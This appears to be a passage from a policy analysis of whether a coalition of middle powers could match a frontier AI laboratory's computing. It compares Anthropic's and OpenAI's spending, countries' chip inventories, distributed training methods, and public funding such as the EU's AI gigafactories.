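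Anthropic and SpaceX have since extended the deal. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it, up to a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. If the price per chip is about the same as in the original deal, $3.1 billion a month rents around 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which is more than Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

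Despite the contract's size, either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice once an initial period is over. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates from the October prospectus that the first notices could come in January and March 2027, so the arrangement could be over by the end of May. Anthropic can cancel if its sales disappoint, but SpaceX can also take the machines back for its own models. A coalition renting on such terms could lose its cluster halfway through a project even if no government ordered it.

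Smaller laboratories also rent chips, and their contracts are closer to what several governments could agree to without much debate. According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), the American start-up Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the monthly payment covers about 70,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, two or three times as many as in the 32,000-chip example cluster.

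OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, so its figures come from people who spoke to reporters after a call with investors on 10 November. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The revenue and loss imply operating costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, more than OpenAI spent on research and development in all of 2025. That total includes salaries, marketing and other expenses, and the reports do not include a figure for computing.

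The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues is probably smaller than it looks. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners.

Anthropic's accounts therefore give the most reliable yearly figures to compare with a coalition's budget. The estimate for research computing again assumes that half the computing goes to research and half to serving customers.

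| Yardstick | Dollars a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four hyperscalers in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Equipment for AI, cloud customers, advertising, retail and more |
| Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months | $70 billion | One laboratory's whole fleet, as it grows |
| Anthropic's third-quarter computing, times four | Nearly $40 billion | One laboratory's whole fleet in mid-2026 |
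| Half of that | Nearly $20 billion | One laboratory's research computing in mid-2026 |
| Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX | $1.8 billion | A cluster large enough for several runs of 10^26 FLOP a year |

The hyperscalers spend more than 35 times the cost of the research computing that a coalition would have to match.

### How customers pay for the next model

A laboratory sells access to its current model. Part of the revenue pays for the chips that answer customers' requests, and the rest can fund experiments and the training of the next model. If that model is better, existing customers use it for more work and new ones arrive, so the laboratory can afford a larger cluster for the one after. As sales grow, investors also become more willing to put in money and suppliers to sign long contracts, so the laboratory can spend some of its future revenue before earning it.

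Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In *AI*, a commentary on the October prospectus, Parekh (2026) calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Computing costs had quadrupled in a year, but revenue had grown almost fifteenfold, leaving about $6 billion that quarter for everything else. Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, which means that those customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

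In the third quarter the ratio worsened to nearly 60 cents because of the expensive short-term rentals. Even so, customer payments covered 97 percent of Anthropic's operating costs. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noting that Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding and still had about $131 billion in the bank in mid-2026.

But customers have not paid for the planned expansion. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while investors and lenders provided $110.8 billion. Its commitments for the next 12 months, excluding staff pay, are about four times its third-quarter revenue, so the plan works only if sales keep growing or investors keep paying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they also rent computing to it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that Broadcom,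 which supplies chips, could provide $42 billion in financing. A public project would struggle to copy these arrangements, because the suppliers are betting on a customer that already has sales.

OpenAI is further from breaking even. Its customers covered a little less than half of its operating costs in the third quarter, and investors covered the rest. It recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, an amount about equal to one quarter's operating loss.

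A publicly financed pool would start in Anthropic's 2023 position, but without private investors. Taxpayers would have to cover all the costs until the coalition had a model people wanted to buy, and probably for some time afterwards. Matching Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on research computing would take nearly $20 billion a year from public budgets, whereas Anthropic covers most of that spending from sales.

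The pool could try to earn revenue later, but it would then need either its own chips for serving customers, which it had hoped to leave to commercial cloud companies, or a share of what those companies charge. Prices in that market are also falling. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has cut prices aggressively to win customers back. If the pool's model were somewhat behind the best, it would have to charge even less.

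## The AI computing middle powers already have

Not all of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at the time, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Each quarter's sales now contain about 2.5 times as much computing power as those of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the industry sold about 13 million H100 equivalents that year. If it sells 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year.

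Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That leaves less than 24 percent for everybody else, including xAI, American cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and every company, university and government in the middle powers.

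Counting chips by location gives somewhat different results. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. By this method, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18 percent is spread across the rest of the world, including the Gulf states and Southeast Asia. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

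### Located, owned and controlled

The 18 percent is an upper limit on the AI computing inside middle powers' borders, and they control much less than that. When an American company owns a data center in Sweden, the Swedish government may have no say over who uses it. Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so Anthropic and OpenAI hardly appear in its figures, although they use more computing than most countries have.

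*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four activities take place in Vietnam. A government's options depend on whether its country has the headquarters or the operations, and Liu and Turobov warn that neither is enough to give it control.

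Estimates of China's share also depend on the method. The ownership-based estimate is 5 percent, and the customs-based estimate is 10 percent. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, or 3 percent of the world's stock. Those chips would explain much of the difference.

For middle powers, the difference between where machines are and who controls them matters most in "sovereign AI" contracts, in which an American supplier builds computing capacity inside the customer's country. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found these arrangements give governments more control over where the machines are and whose law applies, but not over the technology. Abecassis and colleagues write that a foreign provider could insert vulnerabilities,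 manipulate how a model behaves, or cut off access if relations got worse. They accept that a coalition might begin by renting, but want it to move to machines that its members own and that are located in member countries.

Owning computing may also protect a country's access to other people's models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to AI if it already owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. But the forecast measures Europe's share by the data centers located there, regardless of who owns them. Hosting American machines might still give Europe some leverage in a negotiation. Using them to train a model would be harder, because a developer needs exclusive use of tens of thousands of chips for months, and the American owner would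 have to consent throughout. An order like the one on Fable 5 could presumably also apply to an American company's data centers in Europe, because the order binds the company.

Nearly all government-owned AI supercomputers run on chips designed by Nvidia or AMD, so even these machines depend on American technology. A new US export rule could block future chip orders, though it would not disable chips that are already installed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Washington could block chip sales to foreign projects that threatened American dominance in computing. A coalition can therefore rely on the public machines it already has and, somewhat less, on those of its own companies. It might be able to rent the remaining capacity within its borders.

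### Testing the Oxford Martin count

The best-known comparison of countries' AI computing is by Abecassis and colleagues. In October 2025, they counted 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States, for a total of about 1.4 million. Less than three months later, Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count therefore covers less than a tenth of the world's AI computing, and the few countries it leaves out cannot explain the difference.

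The explanation is in the dataset, which Pilz and colleagues built and Epoch AI maintains. They looked for individual machines in company announcements, supercomputer rankings and reports of training runs. They included a machine if it was on one campus and, when it started up, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. They estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of such capacity, mainly because companies have little reason to announce most of what they build.

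The dataset misses some companies and types of chip much more than others. It includes 43 percent of Meta's chips, 10 percent of those belonging to Amazon's cloud division and none of Apple's, according to Epoch AI's *Coverage*. It includes less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly five times the dataset's count for the entire United States. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents, five times the dataset's count for China, according to New York Times figures quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*.

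Governments tend to announce their supercomputers, and Pilz and colleagues think their dataset covers public machines much better than private ones. The count of 79,000 chips for the other G7 countries is consistent with this, since JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 chips, would alone make up 30 percent of it.

The G7 countries certainly have more than 79,000 H100 equivalents within their borders. Pilz and colleagues suggest multiplying each country's total by five to ten to account for machines missing from the data, which gives about 400,000 to 800,000. But most of the missing machines are private, and many of those probably belong to American companies, so the correction adds much more to the computing located in these countries than to the computing their governments could use.

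The ratio between the countries also overstates the middle powers' share if read as a comparison of ownership. In the count, the United States has about 14 times as much computing power as the other six members of the G7 combined. The five hyperscalers alone owned about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so companies and governments in the other six countries would have to own about a million for that ratio to hold. The largest machines they are known to own total less than a tenth of that. European cloud companies such as Nebius and Nscale own more, as does Japan's SoftBank, but there is no full public count.

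The G7 is also an awkward group for this comparison because it includes the UK and Japan, which belong only to the wider coalition, and leaves out South Korea, Australia and 24 of the EU's 27 members. Newer data should allow a better comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its data explorer covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing by September 2026.

### An inventory of machines

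JUPITER, at the Jülich research center, is the largest public machine in the core coalition. Its 24,000 chips have the same main processor as the H100, so each counts as about one H100. It belongs to EuroHPC, the programme through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers together. The next three EuroHPC machines are older or smaller. Leonardo in Italy has nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100s, which have about a third of the H100's peak speed. LUMI in Finland has about 12,000 AMD chips, and MareNostrum 5 in Spain has 4,480 H100s. Together these three equal 11,000 to 14,000 H100s, depending on whether one compares 8-bit or 16-bit speed. The EU has also been adding machines for its AI Factories, centers that give companies and researchers access to computing.

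Abecassis and colleagues expected a French machine, Alice Recoque, to follow in 2026. They describe it as "exascale", meaning that it can do at least 10^18 operations a second. The term refers to the 64-bit operations used in physics and climate science, so it doesn't measure how fast the machine would be at the 8-bit and 16-bit operations used to train AI.

The French developer Mistral probably used one of these machines, Leonardo, to train Mistral Large, whose training run was among the 25 largest on record in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Mistral has since started buying its own chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s, or about 35,000 H100 equivalents. That makes Mistral's site larger than JUPITER, but a coalition could use it only if Mistral joined the project or rented it out.

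Canada and Australia add very little to the core today. Canada's public research clusters have a few thousand modern AI chips in total, and the government plans a much larger public supercomputer under its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. Private developers have announced Canadian data centers of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031, and sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia. These would be far larger than anything in the public sector, but they may not be built, and the developers will rent capacity to any paying customer.

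In the wider coalition, the UK's largest public machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. The British government has promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. South Korea's government bought about 13,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, mostly B200s, with roughly the computing power of 26,000 H100s. That October, Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips over several years. Up to 50,000 were for the government's projects, and most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

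Japan has the most ambitious plan. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded Noetra to develop a Japanese foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to their own uses. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that the company will build a data center with 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of capacity, with support from Japan's economy ministry. The chips would fill 382 racks, which would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion at current quotes, according to Tom's Hardware.

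Noetra's machine will have about as many chips as JUPITER, but a Rubin chip is much faster than an H100. IDC (2026) reports that the new machine will have at least 30 times the 8-bit performance of ABCI 3.0, a leading Japanese public AI supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so Noetra's machine should match at least 180,000 H100s. That is more than twice the Oxford Martin count for six countries. The machine could complete the 10^26 run of the earlier example in perhaps a month. It would take 16 days if Rubin's lead over the H100 were as large in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but the 16-bit lead is smaller.

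Nobody has said when Noetra's own machine will be ready. Noetra will begin on machines run by Japanese computing providers and move to its own later, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Nvidia expected to produce Rubin racks in volume only from the second half of 2026. It also said that the site would support training trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands", which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that the chips will arrive in stages. Noetra's 44 corporate investors want models for robots, factories and logistics, so Japan would have to persuade them to lend the machine to a coalition.

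| Machine | Who controls it | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Core coalition** | | | |
| JUPITER (Germany) | Public | 24,000 | Running |
| Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 (Italy, Finland, Spain) | Public | 11,000–14,000 | Running |
| Mistral's site near Paris | Private | 35,000 | Financed in March 2026 |
| **Added by the wider coalition** | | | |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Public | 5,400 | Running |
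| South Korea's 2025 purchase | Public | 26,000 | Bought in 2025 |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | Public | 6,100 | Running |
| Noetra (Japan) | Private, with state support | At least 180,000 | Planned, no date |

The core coalition has a little over 70,000 H100 equivalents, about half of them public. The wider coalition has about 110,000, and would have about 290,000 once Noetra's machine is running. One leading laboratory's research computing in late 2026 is somewhere between 1 million and 3.5 million H100 equivalents. The core has 2 to 7 percent of that, and the wider coalition would have 8 to 29 percent with Noetra. These totals leave out smaller public clusters, the newest EU machines and most private cloud companies, but even if they were doubled, each coalition would have less computing than one leading laboratory uses for research.

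### One training run on JUPITER

A single final training run is within reach of these machines. At 40 percent utilisation, JUPITER's 24,000 chips would do about 9.6 × 10^18 useful operations a second:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 10.4 million seconds ≈ 120 days

Nobody else could use JUPITER during those four months. Scientists across Europe who rely on it for work such as climate modelling and materials research would have to stop or go elsewhere. The calculation assumes that no time is lost to failed starts, repairs or restarts.

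The four-month estimate is optimistic because it assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout. At 25 percent, the run would take 193 days. If half of the operations went into reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation and the rest ran at 40 percent, it would take about 300 days, and frontier models would have advanced by then. A team that could do all its training in 8-bit arithmetic would need half as long in each case. A run of 10^27 FLOP, which the largest models of 2026 may have used, would take more than three years even at 40 percent utilisation.

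The run would also leave no computing power for experiments. OpenAI's research computing at the end of 2025 equaled about 37 JUPITERs. American companies have had much larger single sites for some time. By June 2025 the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had 300,000 H100 equivalents, and the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

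### Europe's share until 2031

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, down from the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. It forecasts that this share will rise briefly to 8 percent in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5 percent in 2031. The forecast is based on a list of existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts. It assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced and that European policy will not become more ambitious.

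Europe's capacity would grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but its share of the world total would barely change because that total would also grow quickly, to around 370 gigawatts. France would have 37 percent of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9 percent each. Europe 2031 calls these countries the largest "compute owners", although American companies are likely to own or rent many of the data centers.

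The estimate of the present share may be slightly too high. The forecast starts with about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the beginning of 2026 and assumes growth of about 2.2 times a year, which gives 66 gigawatts by the end of the year. Two gigawatts would be only 3 percent of that. Either Europe is falling behind faster than the forecast implies, or the list misses many data centers, which its compilers say is possible.

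With as many chips per gigawatt as Epoch AI found for OpenAI, 2 gigawatts would run between 1.1 million and 1.8 million H100 equivalents, depending on whether the 2 gigawatts includes cooling. All the AI data centers in Europe, whoever owns them, would therefore have about as much computing at the end of 2026 as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15 percent by 2031. Most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided on it in 2026, because large data centers take years to build. It would come mainly out of the American share, since chip factories are already producing almost as much as they can.

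### Training one model on scattered machines

The coalition's computing is spread over many sites in different countries, but a training run normally takes place at a single site. During pretraining, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. Before the next step, all the groups have to average their results so that they continue with identical weights. This takes a fraction of a second over the very fast networks inside a data center, but between countries it can take far longer than the computation.

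Suppose a coalition trains a model with 400 billion weights on two sites with 16,000 H100s each, and every step covers 16 million tokens. The formula for training compute gives about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per step, which the two sites finish in three seconds at 40 percent utilisation. Each site then has to send the other its proposed change to every weight. At two bytes per weight, that is 800 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. The chips would therefore be idle more than 95 percent of the time.

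The coalition could buy a faster connection. Exchanging 800 gigabytes in three seconds would take a little over 2,000 gigabits a second, and a modern pair of optical fibres can carry several times that. The large American companies have connected their campuses this way so that they can work on one model. Pilz and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several sites, and they expect the practice to spread as it gets harder to find enough power in one place. But these companies own or rent all their sites, so they can fit them with the same chips and software.

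The other way is to exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the example would train for 25 minutes and then spend 64 seconds communicating, so they would lose about 4 percent of their time. They can lose less by compressing the data or by continuing to train while it is being sent.

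Developers have used such methods to train real models, though much smaller ones than a coalition would need. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet and released it in early 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It is one of the largest models trained this way, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much computation.

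Spreading training across distant sites makes it less efficient. INTELLECT-1's chips were busy 96 percent of the time when all of them were in the United States and 83 percent when they were spread over three continents. The model also learns a little less from the same amount of computing, because the copies at different sites diverge between synchronizations. In experiments with models of up to 10 billion parameters, Google's researchers found that this effect was negligible with two sites, grew with the number of sites, and shrank as models got larger. Nobody has published a test of whether these findings hold at the frontier.

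Europe's public machines would also be hard to combine because their hardware differs. JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI use three generations of chips from two manufacturers. Developers would have to match each machine's share of the work to its speed, or the fast machines would wait for the slow ones. They would also have to maintain the training software for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Some machines may also need better internal networks, an upgrade that Pilz and colleagues estimate would cost 10 to 20 percent of the price of the whole system.

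Adding Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 to JUPITER would hardly be worth the trouble for pretraining. Together, the three have a little over half of JUPITER's 16-bit speed. Adding them would shorten the 120-day run to about 77 days if the combined system lost no efficiency, or to about 90 days if it were 15 percent less efficient. In the 90-day case, three more countries would have to take their main supercomputers away from their scientists for three months to finish the run one month sooner.

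Scattered machines are much better suited to the rest of the work. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating attempts. A distant site can do that with a copy of the model and occasional updates to its weights, and it only has to send back text. The same goes for synthetic data. Small experiments need no connection between sites. Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar division, in which some facilities join up for pretraining and others work independently. As a start, they point to a project between France's supercomputing agency GENCI and Britain's University of Bristol, in which each country contributes to a shared training process and keeps its data at home. A coalition could therefore count most of its scattered chips towards its research computing, but it would want one large site for the final run.

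## How much public money a coalition could raise

Governments' AI funding announcements are hard to add up. Some combine public money with private pledges, some cover one year and others ten, and many include money for training workers or helping small firms adopt AI. Governments also announce the same money more than once.

The OECD's entry on the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) says Canada's 2024 budget included C$2 billion for computing over five years. The Government of Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* assigns C$700 million of this to private companies' projects and up to C$300 million to a fund that helps firms pay for computing, which leaves about C$1 billion for public supercomputers. A year later, the National Post's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025) reported a C$925.6 million plan,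 but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that money.

In June 2026 the Canadian government launched a national strategy, AI for All, with more than C$2.3 billion in new spending. Only C$700 million was for computing, according to the Canadian Franchise Association's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). That money went into the existing C$300 million fund, bringing it to the C$1 billion that McIntyre (2026) describes in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*. The fund covers up to 80 percent of eligible costs if the computing comes from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled companies. If overlapping amounts are counted only once, Canada has committed a little over C$2.8 billion, or about US$2 billion, to computing.

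On 29 October Prime Minister Carney announced that the Canadian government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages, and Cohere must commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing in Canada by 2030. The two sums may overlap, because Cohere can presumably spend the government's money on computers. Together with the rest of the June strategy, the investment brings Canada's total to about C$6 billion. Meta plans to spend C$13 billion, more than twice as much, on a single data center in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

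### What governments have committed

The sums for the EU and Canada in the table below run to November 2026. The sums for the other governments date from 2023 to 2025, so they leave out later additions, and some of the money is already spent. The table excludes Japan's ¥10 trillion plan for semiconductors and AI and South Korea's ₩150 trillion growth fund, the largest headline figures in Asia, because most of that money is for chip factories and other industries.

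| Government | Public money for AI | Period | US$ billion | Of which clearly computing | Private pledges, not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core coalition** | | | | | |
| EU and member states, joint programmes | €4.6 billion firm, up to €12.6 billion | Several years, partly after 2027 | 5–15 | All | At least €20 billion sought |
| France | About €2.5 billion | Several years | 3 | Not separated | €109 billion, announced February 2025 |
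| Germany | About €1.6 billion | 2021–2025 parliamentary term | 2 | Not separated | – |
| Canada | About C$6 billion | About five years | 4 | C$2.8 billion | – |
| Australia | About A$0.5 billion | Several years | 0.3 | Not separated | – |
| **Added by the wider coalition** | | | | | |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion | 2026–2030 | 3 | Over £1 billion | £31 billion from US companies, announced September 2025 |
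| Japan | About ¥1 trillion for a domestic AI model | Five years | 6–7 | Not separated | – |
| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion | 2026 alone | 7 | About ₩2 trillion | – |

The core coalition's commitments add up to about $15 billion, or $24 billion if the EU's plans are fully funded. The wider coalition's commitments add up to between $31 billion and $40 billion. These totals may count some money twice, since France and Germany could be paying their shares of the EU programmes out of their national AI budgets.

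The core's commitments average perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion a year over the years they cover. The wider coalition's come to about $12 billion to $14 billion a year, but more than half of this is South Korea's 2026 budget, most of which is not for computing. Anthropic was spending nearly $20 billion a year on research computing in mid-2026. Even if every core government dropped its existing plans and pooled its whole AI budget, the core would have at most a quarter of the money needed to match that one laboratory.

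The private pledges are far larger than the public commitments, but a coalition cannot count on that money. The investors will own the data centers they fund and rent them to the highest bidder, which will often be an American company.

### The gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories are the closest existing thing to a pool. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for the gigafactories, which are very large AI data centers. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response "overwhelming".

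The European Commission opened a tender for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU itself, and private investors would provide at least €20 billion.

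Brookings concludes that the public commitment fell in those 18 months. That is a little harsh, because the original €20 billion was never going to be entirely public. The Commission had described a fund in which the EU budget would absorb some of other investors' risk. Even the full €30 billion, about $35 billion, is only about 5 percent of four American companies' combined capital spending in 2026.

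Only about €2 billion of the €10 billion in public money is certain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which runs until 2027, and participating states must match it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which member states have yet to agree on. The four American companies spend €2 billion in a little over a day.

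The EU won't pay for construction either. An EU regulation adopted in early 2026 allowed public authorities to pay part of the cost of the computers or to promise to buy computing time once the site was running, but the tender uses only the second method. Investors have to finance the whole site first, but they can borrow more easily because they already have a customer.

The tender limits the EU's purchases to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states have to pay at least as much. At that limit, the EU could spend its full €5 billion only if the equipment in all the gigafactories cost about €29 billion. Buildings and power supply would bring the total well above the €30 billion the Commission expects. Either investors will have to put in much more than €20 billion, or the EU will spend less than it has offered.

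In return for funding, public authorities get a share of each gigafactory's computing time, which they must divide among researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Most of the remaining time goes to commercial customers, who can come from anywhere in the world. The tender allows hyperscalers to be major customers and exempts the services they run there from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future thinks hyperscalers may well be needed, because few European customers can commit to buying computing on this scale. A coalition could therefore end up helping American companies expand in Europe while its own developers wait for chips.

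EuroHPC JU also expects the programme's sites to be spread across at least seven member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Spreading the sites makes it easier for governments to agree on the programme, and 18 have signed its joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. But a coalition would still want one large site for its final training run.

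The tender has already been delayed twice. Bids were due on 12 November, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since three weeks remained and companies tend to submit complicated bids at the last moment. The second delay is more worrying. On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their contributions. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) tells companies that had already started or submitted a bid to enter it again.

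EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so Brookings expects the first sites around mid-2028. If choosing the winners takes as long as originally planned, the delayed lot will be ready about three months later, in the autumn of 2028, more than three and a half years after the first announcement.

### What governments have paid for before

Present commitments are a poor guide to what governments could raise if they considered frontier AI essential. The table below compares three possible budgets with each coalition's economy. According to IMF estimates from October 2025, the core coalition had a combined GDP of about $25 trillion that year and the wider coalition about $35 trillion. The middle row is Leicht's $500 billion project, spread evenly over four years.

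| Budget per year | Share of core coalition's GDP | Share of wider coalition's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.2 percent | 0.14 percent |
| $125 billion | 0.5 percent | 0.35 percent |
| $250 billion | 1 percent | 0.7 percent |

European governments have recently found sums of this size several times. EU members increased their annual defence spending from a little over €200 billion in 2021 to about €380 billion in 2025. That increase, around $190 billion a year, is 50 percent more than the middle budget in the table. In 2025 NATO members, including most EU countries, also agreed to raise their core defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035. EU countries spent about 2.1 percent in 2025, so reaching this target would cost them more than the largest budget.

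Germany could pay for the smallest budget by itself. In March 2025, its parliament changed the constitution so that the government could borrow €500 billion for infrastructure over 12 years, an average of €42 billion ($49 billion) a year. Germany had already created a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces in 2022.

The EU has also borrowed jointly on this scale. Its pandemic recovery programme, NextGenerationEU, allowed it to raise up to about €800 billion in current prices. That is about $155 billion a year over the six years from 2021 to 2026, although member states did not take up all the loans. During the energy crisis that began in 2021, EU governments set aside more than €500 billion in under two years to protect households and companies from high prices.

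These cases show that Europe could raise $125 billion a year, but they had advantages that an AI project would lack. Voters could see the emergency, and most of the money stayed in the country that spent it or came back to it. Energy support lowered people's bills, and each government spent its recovery money on a national plan. A joint AI laboratory would spend most of its money in one or two countries and on imported chips, and it might produce no results for years.

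Canada has no similar precedent, but its November 2026 budget shows that it can spend far more on a priority than it does on AI. The government proposed another C$52 billion for electrification (Reevely, 2026, *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*). About three-quarters of that would come from extending tax credits for companies that invest. If the core coalition's members contributed in proportion to GDP, Canada would pay about $4.5 billion of a $50 billion annual budget, which is a little more each year than everything it has committed to AI so far.

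### Borrowing together

The EU could not cover Europe's share of the core coalition's $125 billion budget from its ordinary spending. That share would be about $105 billion (€90 billion) a year, nearly half of the EU's annual budget of just under €200 billion. Most of the EU budget already goes to farmers and poorer regions.

Brookings proposes that the EU issue a European Strategic AI Bond to pay for computing, electricity, semiconductors and model development. It cites a 2023 IMF staff paper which found that investors want more jointly issued European debt because it is safe and easy to trade. The paper argued that the EU could therefore issue a substantial amount without raising overall borrowing costs.

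All 27 governments must agree to a long-term EU budget and to any change in the EU's sources of revenue, and national parliaments must also ratify the revenue changes. A single government can block the money or demand something in return. Even in the pandemic, the EU did not sell its first recovery bonds until June 2021, 11 months after national leaders agreed on the programme. Repayment of this debt begins in 2028 and will take up part of the next budget, though Brookings thinks the EU will probably refinance it. Opponents would probably also go to court over whether the EU may borrow for AI.

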